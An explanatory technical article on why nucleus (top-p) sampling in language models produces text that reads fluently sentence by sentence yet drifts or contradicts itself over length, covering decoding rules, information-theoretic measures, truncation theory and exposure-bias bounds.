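# Why nucleus (top-p) sampling yields locally fluent but globally incoherent long text

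## How top-p sampling writes text, and the failure it leaves

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, is a rule for choosing each token (a word or a piece of a word) when a language model generates text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far. Top-p sampling then picks one at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, typically 0.9 or 0.95. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rule. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calls it the default in the deployed conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

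Text sampled with top-p is mostly grammatical and seldom gets stuck repeating itself. As it grows longer, though, it can drift off its subject or contradict earlier statements. This is usually called local fluency (natural wording within and between neighboring sentences) without global coherence (one consistent topic, set of facts, cast of people and purpose throughout). The cause could be the sampling rule, the model that supplies the probabilities, or the practice of writing one token at a time. These are hard to separate because all three are involved in every sentence a model writes.

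### One token at a time

Call the tokens of a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. At any position, the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary form the next-token distribution, which is the model's entire output. To write a text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

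The chain rule is an identity, so, as Aboulalaâ stresses, if every token comes from the unaltered next-token distribution, the finished text is an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, even though each draw uses only the probabilities for the next token. If text sampled this way rambles, the rambling was already in the model's probabilities. The procedure does, however, keep every token once it is written. A person who notices on page three that page one was wrong can go back and correct it, but here the mistake stays and every later distribution depends on it.

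The model computes each distribution from raw scores, called logits, one for every token. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities by dividing exp(z_v), for each token v, by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u. An exponential is never zero, so each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary keeps some probability, even if it would be absurd as the next word. The many tokens with very low probability at a given step make up the tail.

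### Rules for picking the token

Turning these distributions into text is called decoding, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods in use. A small example shows how the few that matter here differ. Suppose only seven tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.45, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here the one at 0.45. It can miss a more probable text that begins with a less probable token. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts, extending each by one token, and then keeping only the most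 probable ones. The number it keeps is the beam width.

Full sampling, also called pure or ancestral sampling, draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The dart hits the longest piece more often than any other piece, but at this step it misses the longest piece 55% of the time.

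Temperature adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. It divides every raw score by a number T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities, but every token keeps some chance of being chosen.

Truncation sampling does make pieces disappear. It sets the probability of some tokens to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws from those; the tokens it keeps are the candidate set. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number k of the likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling lets the number vary. Holtzman and colleagues define the top-p vocabulary V⁽ᵖ⁾ as the smallest set of tokens for which

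Σ P(x | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ≥ p, summing over the x in V⁽ᵖ⁾.

Write p′ for what that sum actually comes to, which may be slightly more than p. The new distribution is then

P′(x | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = P(x | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p′ if x is in V⁽ᵖ⁾, and 0 otherwise.

With p = 0.9 in the example, the running total down the list goes 0.45, 0.70, 0.82, 0.90. The fourth token reaches the threshold, so four tokens stay and the last three, worth 0.10 between them, go to zero. Dividing the survivors by 0.90 gives 0.50, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.09. Here are the seven probabilities under each single-step rule, rounded:

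| Token | Full sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

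Samplers conventionally apply temperature before truncation, so a value of p means little unless the temperature is also given. With p = 0.9, the sampler would keep two of the seven tokens at temperature 0.5 and six at temperature 2.

Top-p sampling has an advantage over top-k because the size of its candidate set varies. In Aboulalaâ's example, nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is" falls on one token, so a fixed k of 40 would let in 39 bad ones. After "The story begins with", hundreds of tokens are reasonable, and the same k would exclude most of them. Top-p sampling keeps one or two candidates in the first case and many in the second. Holtzman and colleagues put the usual range between one and a thousand.

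### The problem behind top-p

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and found that existing decoding rules failed in opposite directions. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 produced a plausible clause about a study and its authors, reached the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, and then kept repeating it. With a width of 64 or more, the model's most probable continuation was to stop immediately. The repetition also occurred with other prompts. Among passages of up to 200 tokens, 74% of those generated by greedy decoding and 29% of those generated by beam search with a width of 16 ended in a phrase that appeared at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human passages.

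Searching for the most probable text leads to repetition partly because of feedback. For the vast majority of phrases Holtzman and colleagues tried, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. The most probable text is also atypical, which Aboulalaâ illustrates with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it turns up about once in 38,000 tries, and ordinary runs contain about ten tails. Human writing is like the ordinary runs in that it regularly includes less probable words. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is built into language use, because people avoid stating the obvious.

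Full sampling failed in the opposite way, drifting from the same unicorn opening to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a quotation that reads "Lunch, marge." The team blamed the tail, the tokens that are individually improbable but collectively too common. Aboulalaâ roughly calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will contain about fifteen tail tokens, and the chance that it contains none is below one in four million. Aboulalaâ also claims that one such token derails everything after it, but the calculation doesn't show this. Plenty of low-probability tokens are harmless, and people use them too, though fifteen in a page of text still create many chances to go wrong.

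Top-p sampling was the compromise, and it worked by its developers' own measures. At p = 0.95, only 0.36% of passages ended in a loop. The text had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) of 13.1, compared with 12.4 for human text and 22.7 for full sampling. Top-p sampling also scored best in an evaluation that combined human judgements with statistics.

All this concerns open-ended writing, where the prompt leaves a lot of freedom. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared decoding rules across five tasks and found that deterministic rules like beam search worked better for directed tasks such as translation, where the input largely fixes the output, while random ones worked better for story generation.

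It also concerns a base model, which was trained only to predict text. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to answer requests in a preferred way. That further training changes the next-token distributions before any decoding rule is applied.

Users of commercial models also have less control over the sampling rule than they once did. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, temperature and top_p can be set only when the model's reasoning effort is "none". Claude Sonnet 5, launched on June 30, is stricter and returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k (Anthropic, 2026). Users can't tell from a locked setting which sampling rule the company itself applies.

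### Entropy, log loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Much of the evidence on long text consists of measurements of the model's own probabilities. Four quantities recur, and one example with two outcomes illustrates them all. Suppose human writers continue "The whales were stranded on the" with "beach" with probability 0.9 and "coast" with probability 0.1, while a model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Call the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q. All logarithms are natural.

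Entropy is the uncertainty in a distribution, the average of the negative log probability over its own outcomes:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x)

The model's entropy is 0.611. A model that gave "beach" probability 1 would have entropy 0, and an even split would have 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. The human distribution is more lopsided than the model's, so its entropy is lower, at 0.325.

Log loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to what people actually wrote:

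L(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The outcomes come from P and the probabilities from Q. Here it is 0.9 × 0.357 + 0.1 × 1.204 = 0.441.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. On human text, that average is the log loss, and the perplexity in this example is 1.55. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain, so a fair die has a perplexity of 6. Researchers also compute it on generated text, and on the model's own outputs in this example it would be 1.84.

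KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra log loss that comes from using the model's distribution in place of the true one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)) = L(P, Q) − H(P)

That gives 0.441 − 0.325 = 0.116. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric, since swapping P and Q gives 0.154. The direction matters in practice because training minimises log loss on human text. This amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), since the entropy of human text does not depend on the model. If Q gave "coast" a probability of zero, the log loss would be infinite. Spreading a little probability too widely increases the loss far less, which is one reason why trained models have fat tails.

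For whole texts, the same quantities apply at every position, but they also depend on who wrote the preceding tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines the model's entropy at step t as the average of −log Q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) when the model has written both the token and everything before it. The log loss at step t is the same average when a human wrote all of it. The paper calls a model calibrated if the two are equal. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 and the log loss is 0.441, so the model is more uncertain than its log loss on human text warrants. The paper associates too much entropy with text that seems incoherent, and too little with text that repeats itself.

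### Four failures that often run together

People use "incoherent" for at least four kinds of bad text. The first is repetition, such as the university's name repeated over and over. The second is word salad, such as "Lunch, marge", where the wording breaks down within a sentence or two. The third is factual error, a false claim in text that may otherwise be clear, consistent and on topic. The fourth, which top-p sampling leaves behind, is drift with self-contradiction, where the sentences are fine individually but don't fit together as one text.

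When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed repetitive text, "world modeling failures" such as fires burning under water, and "unnatural topic switching" as separate weaknesses. Holtzman and colleagues report that the best GPT-2 samples of that time came from top-k sampling. Abrupt changes of subject therefore predate top-p.

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark errors in news-style paragraphs using ten finer categories, which the researchers refined over several pilot rounds. Two of the categories cover drift. "Off-Prompt" is for text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it. "Self-Contradiction" is for text that contradicts itself, such as a statement that Amtrak plans to lay off many employees but has no plans to cut their hours. "Incoherent" is narrower than the everyday word and covers only confusing text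 that fits no other category, such as text about a mother who gives her kids cheese toast and draws a map of it on the toast. A sentence about "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" falls under "Encyclopedic", which covers claims the reader knows to be wrong.

Factual error needs the clearest separation from drift, because it can occur in a single sentence and has a different source. Aboulalaâ points out that the training objective rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Word salad and drift can hide each other. Dou and colleagues found that text from GPT-2 Small, the weakest model they tested, was so often incoherent that it had little opportunity to contradict itself. A passage has to make claims before they can conflict. A decoding rule that removes word salad may therefore well make drift easier to see without causing more of it.

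*Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) includes its authors' informal review of the generated stories. They found the top-p stories vivid and fun to read, but the stories did not often stay on topic. Some included too many topics, and others changed topic suddenly.

The best-known example comes from Holtzman and colleagues, who prompted a model with one sentence from a news report about the record numbers of whales, most of them young, that have stranded in Western Australia since 2008. The top-p continuation, about 80 words long, begins with calves caught in the nets of whaling stations. It then turns to pilot whales migrating to their feeding grounds, the decline of wild populations, and a limit of one breeding site a year. After a stray image credit, the shrinking animals are petrels, which are seabirds, and there will soon be room for only "a few new fowl". Holtzman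 and colleagues wrote that "the model appears to confuse whales with birds". The human-written article goes on to give poor nutrition as the cause of the strandings and quotes a researcher on it.

The top-p passage reads almost normally from one sentence to the next. It has a grammatical slip near the end, but migration, breeding sites and declining populations are all normal topics for a wildlife report. They fit birds as well as whales, which may be how the passage switched from whales to birds. Each sentence follows from the one before it, but the link to the strandings gets weaker each time. This interpretation is based on one passage from a small 2019 model, so it can't show how often such switches happen.

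Top-p sampling can write only tokens from the candidate set, so every piece of "Petrels" was likely enough at its step to make the cut, and none came from the excluded tail. A low enough p would have excluded the word, but Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling methods start to behave like greedy decoding when their settings are too low, and the loops return.

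## Theory of a single step: what cutting the tail removes and what it keeps

Top-p sampling depends on Holtzman and colleagues' argument that a model's probabilities are trustworthy for the most likely tokens but unreliable in the tail, which gets too much probability overall. Their evidence is that cutting the tail improved the text. This fits the argument, but it doesn't explain why a model's errors would be concentrated in the tail or how much of the tail to cut.

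### Smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an explanation. They treat the model's next-token distribution P as a mixture of two others:

P(x) = λ P\*(x) + (1 − λ) Q(x)

P\* is the true distribution, which human writing follows in that context. Q is a smoothing distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary nearly the same probability, and the weight λ is close to 1. The true support is the set of tokens with nonzero probability under P\*. Hewitt and colleagues see truncation as an attempt to recover that support when only P is known.

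Training pushes a model to include some of Q, partly because the log loss is infinite when a token appears that the model assigned zero probability. Developers also mostly train on each document only once, which adds to this pressure because every training step brings new text that may contain unexpected tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues show how smoothing can affect text from a much simpler model, a 5-gram model, which picks each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. They mixed its distribution with a uniform one and sampled from the result. As soon as they sampled a word that had never followed the previous four in training, the text became strings like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused". The new four-word context had never occurred in training, so only the uniform distribution remained.

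A neural model handles unfamiliar contexts much better, and Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture idealized. But the mixture predicts that people will choose tokens from the cut region less often than P implies, because almost all of Q lies outside the candidate set.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models, including GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. Their measurements allow a rough check of the mixture. With p = 0.9, top-p cut 8% of the model's probability on average, and 8.8% of the tokens in the human text fell in the cut region. With p = 0.95, the figures were 4% and 4.7%. If smoothing made up three percentage points of the 8% cut at p = 0.9, the mixture would predict that about 5% of the human tokens fall in the cut region, compared with the measured 8.8%.

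So the region that top-p cuts doesn't seem to have too much probability overall, at least when a human wrote the preceding text. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this result is an average and doesn't prove the individual probabilities right. A model can get the tail's total right and still spread it over the wrong tokens. An excess from smoothing could also cancel out a shortfall on specialised words.

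### The softmax bottleneck

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces tail errors to the model's architecture instead. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix W that has one row for each token. The result is a raw score for each token. In the GPT-2 models the paper tested, d was around a thousand and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only about a thousand independent directions, so the model cannot produce most conceivable distributions over the vocabulary. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. If human language needs more directions than d, as the researchers who first described the bottleneck suspected, a model must get some probabilities wrong however long it trains.

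In the smoothing account, the error is a small, even amount of probability added to every token. In the bottleneck account, the model's probabilities for different tokens are tied together, which can make a particular bad token more probable than a good one. No threshold can then remove the bad token without also removing the good one.

Finlayson and colleagues built a sampler that gets around this. For each token it draws, it uses W to check whether a true distribution that gives the token zero probability could have led a perfectly trained model to the same output. If not, the token must be in the true support, and the sampler keeps it even if it ranks low. In pilot tests on GPT-2, no method scored best at every model size on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. With strict cut-offs, the new sampler beat its ordinary counterpart at all four sizes,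 by two or three points out of 100. Human judges preferred it only narrowly, and pairing it with a top-p cut-off made it significantly worse. Its MAUVE score rose as the team gave it more information from W, which is the most direct evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors.

The same paper proves that a plain threshold removes every false token if the model doesn't underestimate any token too much. Suppose the model gives every token x at least e^−δ times its true probability, so that P(x) ≥ P\*(x) e^−δ. The tokens in the true support then have a total model probability of at least e^−δ. Any token outside the support therefore has a probability of at most 1 − e^−δ, and a cut-off at that level removes it.

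Hewitt and colleagues suggest thinking of cut-offs of about 0.0009. At that value, the guarantee holds only if the model never underestimates any token by more than about 0.09%, which is implausible for a real model. The proof shows why thresholds can work in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that the ones people use will work.

Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, object that the bottleneck may not be the only source of overestimation and doesn't explain the rescaling step. Their account assumes nothing about where the errors come from. They imagine a game in which one player chooses how to sample the next token. An opponent then chooses the true distribution, anywhere within a fixed distance of the model's, to make the sampled token as improbable as possible. If the opponent can shift 0.01 of the probability, any token below 0.01 might really have probability zero,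 while a token at 0.5 is hardly affected. Chen and colleagues prove that the first player's best strategy is, to a first approximation, to cut the tail and rescale the rest. On this view, truncation protects against errors of unknown origin, and it makes sense even if many of the tokens it cuts are good.

### Good tokens cut, poor tokens kept

Top-p adds the most likely tokens to its candidate set until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. This leads to opposite mistakes in different contexts.

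When one token dominates, top-p can cut good alternatives. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". With p = 0.95, "Trump" is then the only candidate, so the model can't name any other Donald. After "My name", the word "is" also has a probability of 0.96, so top-p removes "was". At this setting, top-p can remove a token with a probability of almost 0.05. That is about 2,500 times the probability it would have if all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, which is too high for smoothing to explain.

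Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this mistake encourages loops, because when the dominant token continues a loop, no other token can be sampled to end it. To test this, they gave GPT-2 Large prompts that already repeated a phrase several times. The model kept repeating in 47% of completions with top-p, but in 26% with their own rule, eta-sampling. Cutting alternatives can also be useful. After a prompt that listed countries with their capitals, top-p left only the correct capital.

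When the distribution is flat, top-p has to go far down the ranking to reach p, so it can keep poor tokens. Aboulalaâ notes that this can let in rare tokens. Hewitt and colleagues, however, consider the wide candidate set correct. After "The", for example, top-p with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand words, and a great many words can follow "The".

Hewitt and colleagues assume that flat distributions contain less smoothing than peaked ones, because a distribution usually becomes flat when the training text supplies many examples of different continuations. They concede that this is probably their "most tenuous assumption". A distribution might also be flat because the model has little information about which continuation is right. Top-p treats the two cases identically, so it keeps poor tokens when the model lacks information.

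### Why the errors that remain read well

To illustrate top-p with invented numbers, suppose a report on stranded whales has reached the words "Researchers are worried about the". Fifty words fit both the grammar and the topic, each with a probability of 0.015, for a total of 0.75. Another 150 words fit the grammar but not the topic. The context makes each of them a tenth as likely, at 0.0015, for a total of 0.225. The remaining tokens are ungrammatical and share the last 0.025.

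With p = 0.9, top-p keeps the 50 words that fit the topic and 100 of the 150 that don't, and it cuts every ungrammatical token. Every draw is therefore grammatical, but after rescaling, one in six is off topic (0.15 / 0.9). To exclude all the off-topic words, p would have to drop to 0.75.

Errors inside the nucleus probably read fluently because the last few words usually determine what kind of word can come next. This pushes ungrammatical tokens deep into the tail, where top-p removes them. The topic and the facts established earlier often only shift probability among the words that grammar allows, so wrong words can remain likely enough to stay in the nucleus.

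There is evidence for parts of this explanation. Hewitt and colleagues also sampled from their 5-gram model without smoothing. This version can only produce a word that followed the same four words somewhere in its training text, so it never leaves its support. Its text is locally coherent but wanders. One passage moves from a quadcopter's flight controller to a discontinued sensor board, and then to the claim that "everyone involved lived to sing another day". Four words of context are enough for local fluency, and staying within the support doesn't add global coherence. But a neural model has access to far more context, so this result shows only that text can be locally fluent without being globally coherent.

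Garcés Arias and colleagues ran three sizes of GPT-2 over 600 human-written passages and checked which of the writers' tokens were missing from each model's 50 most likely. Only 2.7% of the tokens in function words, such as "the" and "of", which hold a sentence together, were missing, compared with 24.4% of those in content words, such as nouns and verbs, which carry its subject. The analysis used top-k rather than top-p and didn't control for how common each word is. It also counted only what people wrote, so it doesn't measure how strongly an earlier topic lowers the probability of an unsuitable noun, and that part of the explanation is still an inference.

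### The cost of one cut

Cutting tokens makes the sampling distribution differ from the model's, whether or not the tokens were bad. Let m be the kept mass, the total probability of the candidate set (p′ in the definition of top-p). Each kept token then has probability P′(x) = P(x)/m.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. The kept tokens rise from m to 1 in total, a gain of 1 − m, and the cut tokens lose the same amount. So

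TV(P′, P) = ½ [(1 − m) + (1 − m)] = 1 − m

The KL divergence is just as simple, because P′(x)/P(x) equals 1/m for every kept token:

KL(P′‖P) = Σ P′(x) log (1/m) = −log m

With p = 0.9, m is at least 0.9, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1 and KL(P′‖P) is at most 0.105 nats. But KL(P‖P′) is infinite whenever top-p cuts anything, because P′ gives zero probability to tokens that P can produce.

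*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extends the first formula to pairs of rules. Top-p, top-k and most other truncation rules keep the top of the same ranked list, so at a given step, one of any two candidate sets contains the other. The distance between the two rules at that step is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller kept mass to the larger.

Their proof also gives an intuitive way to interpret the number. We can get an exact top-p sample by drawing a token from the full distribution and, if it falls outside the candidate set, drawing again from that set. The second draw happens with probability 1 − m, so with p = 0.9, top-p replaces the model's choice at no more than one step in ten on average.

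Changes this small still lead to different texts. Khanbayov and Kurban had Qwen3-1.7B solve maths problems under two common sampling rules and linked the draws so that the outputs stayed identical for as long as possible. The outputs had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and in 93.5% after 1,024. Yet across eight pairs of rules, accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. We can therefore infer little from a large distance between two rules about which one produces better text, although short maths answers are a poor test of coherence.

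### Rescaling at every step

Dividing by m at each step also changes which whole texts are likely. Take a text y of T tokens, all of which survive the cut. Top-p gives it the probability

P′(y) = P(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)

where m₁ is the kept mass at the first step, and so on. One could instead rescale once, at the end. That would mean giving zero probability to every text that contains a cut token and dividing the rest by a single constant, their total probability. The surviving texts would then keep the same relative probabilities as in the model. With rescaling at every step they don't, because each text has its own product of kept masses. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call this effect local normalization distortion.

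One illustration uses the prompt "The cat sat on" and keeps the two most likely tokens at each step. The model gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "the" a probability of 0.3. The two most likely tokens after "a" have a combined probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.8 after "the". The continuation "a fence" has a probability of 0.01 in the model. Rescaling once, across all the two-token continuations that survive the cut, raises this to 0.038. Rescaling at every step raises it to 0.125, because the second step divides by 0.2. Rescaling at every step therefore favours paths on which the cut removed more probability, which tend to be the ones where the model was less certain.

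Over a long text, this effect could become extreme. If two texts differ only in that one has 100 steps with a kept mass of 0.9 where the other has a kept mass of 1, top-p favours the first by 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000 to 1, relative to rescaling once. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since in practice most pairs of texts pass through a similar mix of certain and uncertain steps.

Kempton and Burrell measured the actual size with Llama 2-7B. They generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts under each rule and calculated how much the rescaling had changed the relative probability of the two texts in each pair. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings that rescale by the same amount on average. These are the median factors, converted from their logarithms:

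| Matched settings | Top-k | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, T = 0.91, p = 0.77 | 5,600 | 74 | 11 |
| k = 50, T = 0.95, p = 0.88 | 27 | 11 | 2.9 |
| k = 150, T = 0.99, p = 0.96 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

At p = 0.88, the factor was 16 or more for one pair in ten, compared with about 3,500 for top-k with k = 50. Top-p causes distortion, but far less than in the illustration. Kempton and Burrell expect it to shrink further in models that are more certain about the next token.

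If every text had the same product of kept masses, rescaling would leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so the distortion comes from variation in that product between texts. Top-k does worse than top-p because the probability held by a fixed number of tokens varies widely between contexts, while top-p always keeps a total between p and 1.

Researchers dispute whether this distortion makes text worse. Kempton and Burrell compared the two ways of rescaling on 15-token samples. At the same level of diversity, rescaling once produced texts to which the model assigned higher probability. Top-k and top-p also performed equally well when rescaled once, so Kempton and Burrell attributed top-k's usual disadvantage entirely to the distortion.

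Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, found the opposite on texts of up to 512 tokens from Pythia, a family of small open models. Rescaling once takes too much computation to do exactly, so they approximated it by generating 100,000 texts per setting and accepting or rejecting them by a statistical rule. For the largest model at p = 0.9, MAUVE was 0.51 with rescaling at every step and 0.11 with rescaling once. Texts rescaled once were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or code.

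The formula helps explain why. A loop is highly predictable, so its kept masses are close to 1 and rescaling at every step raises its probability only slightly. Less predictable text gains more, and so does longer text, because it is rescaled more times. The two teams probably disagree because they measured quality differently. Kempton and Burrell used the model's own probability, which is high for repetitive text, while Gareev and colleagues used similarity to human writing. The second measure is closer to what readers care about, though neither team had people rate the texts. The preference for less predictable text that helps against loops might also encourage drift, but neither team tested that.

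### What a token's probability doesn't reveal

All of these rules work from one next-token distribution at a time. By the chain rule, a token's probability is the total probability of all continuations that begin with it. Two tokens can therefore have the same probability even if one leads mostly to coherent continuations and the other mostly to poor ones.

At some point in the whale report, "calves" and "colonies" might both have a probability of 0.04, even though "colonies" makes the text more likely to drift to seabirds. A rule that uses only the tokens' probabilities treats them alike. If both are in the candidate set, it draws them equally often, and lowering p eventually removes both.

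The later distributions could show the difference, but computing them requires running the model on the possible continuations, as lookahead methods do for a small number of them. Checking every continuation is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Chen and colleagues define their game over whole texts but solve it one step at a time, because the size of the full problem grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length.

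## Theory of long text: how small errors build up

Sampling one wrong word, such as "colonies" instead of "calves", does little damage by itself. Theories of long text differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens afterwards.

### Exposure bias

During training, a model predicts each token from context that a person wrote, but during generation it predicts from context that it wrote itself, including its mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could create a feedback loop in which an odd token makes the context unfamiliar, the model's predictions get worse, and more odd tokens follow.

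Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, formalise how these errors build up using imitation learning, in which machines learn a task by copying an expert. A self-driving car trained only on an expert's driving in the middle of the lane has no examples of how to steer back from the verge. For text, the expert is the human writer, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Ordinary language-model training is therefore behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions only in situations the expert got into.

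Take the KL divergence between the human next-token distribution and the model's, average it over human-written contexts and over all T steps of a text, and call the result ε. The regret R is the same divergence added up over the T steps, but in contexts the model wrote. Arora and colleagues give the limits

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if the model predicts as well on text it generated as on human text, so errors add up without causing more errors. The upper limit applies if the first mistake puts the model in a context where it predicts so badly that every later step goes wrong too. In that case, the chance of a mistake by step t is roughly tε, and summing this over T steps gives a total on the order of T²ε. With ε = 0.001, the limits are 0.1 and 10 for a text of 100 tokens, and 1 and 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

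Regret can fall outside this range at either end. The upper limit comes from a setting where the loss at each step is at most 1, but KL divergence has no maximum, so a model that has gone badly off track could exceed it. A model could fall below Tε if its output led to contexts where it predicts well. The range is also very wide. In Arora and colleagues' tests, on texts of up to 512 tokens, GPT-2's regret was less than twice the lower limit.

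### When length does no harm

The quadratic limit goes back to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, who showed that a learner can really do that badly in a task with only three states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training with log loss can avoid this. By the chain rule, minimising log loss token by token is the same as fitting the distribution over whole texts. Suppose that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the human distribution exactly. After training on n texts, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the model's texts and human ones is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

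2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of distributions the model could represent, treated as finite for simplicity. The length T doesn't appear explicitly and could matter only through |Π|, which need not grow with T if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as in transformers, the standard design for language models.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if someone scored whole texts for coherence from 0 to 1, the model's average would be below the human average by at most the Hellinger distance, however long the texts were.

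The guarantee fails without the assumption that the model can represent the human distribution. In some cases, the best available parameters give a small squared distance d, but next-token training leads to parameters with a squared distance on the order of T × d for texts of T tokens. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.0001 could become 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens. Every training objective that adds up a loss per token has this weakness. A different statistical method avoids it in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

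The softmax bottleneck is one reason to think that real models can't represent the human distribution exactly. To that extent, compounding errors come from the model and its training, and would occur with full sampling too. The guarantee covers full sampling but not top-p. If top-p cut 10% of the probability at every step, even a perfect model could produce only about 0.003% of human-written 100-token texts, weighted by how often people write them. Its output would be distributed very differently from human text, but wouldn't necessarily be less coherent.

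### Nearly right at every step

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, ask what a small error per token guarantees about a model's own text. They look at its entropy rate, which is its entropy over whole texts divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the KL divergence between human text and the model is at most ε per token, and let M be the size of the vocabulary. Then the gap between the model's log loss on human text and its entropy rate is at most

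√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) / T)

To rule out infinite values, the theorem first mixes a tiny share ε of uniformly random text into the model.

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a KL divergence of D, the average of any quantity differs between them by at most √(2D) times the quantity's largest possible size. Over a whole text, D is about Tε. The quantity here is the negative log probability of the text, which is at most about T log M. Dividing by T gives the result per token.

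For a vocabulary of 50,000, log M is 10.8 nats, the entropy of picking words completely at random. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound reaches that value when ε is about 0.0005, so at any larger ε it rules nothing out. To guarantee a gap below 1 nat, ε would have to be below about 0.000004. Real models have a much larger ε. Braverman and colleagues list two models trained on the same corpus, with perplexities of 29.8 and 28.1. Their log losses differ by 0.059 nats, so the weaker model must be at least 0.059 nats from the human distribution, over a hundred times 0.0005.

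A limit this loose allows a large gap but doesn't imply one. It also allows the entropy to be either too low or too high.

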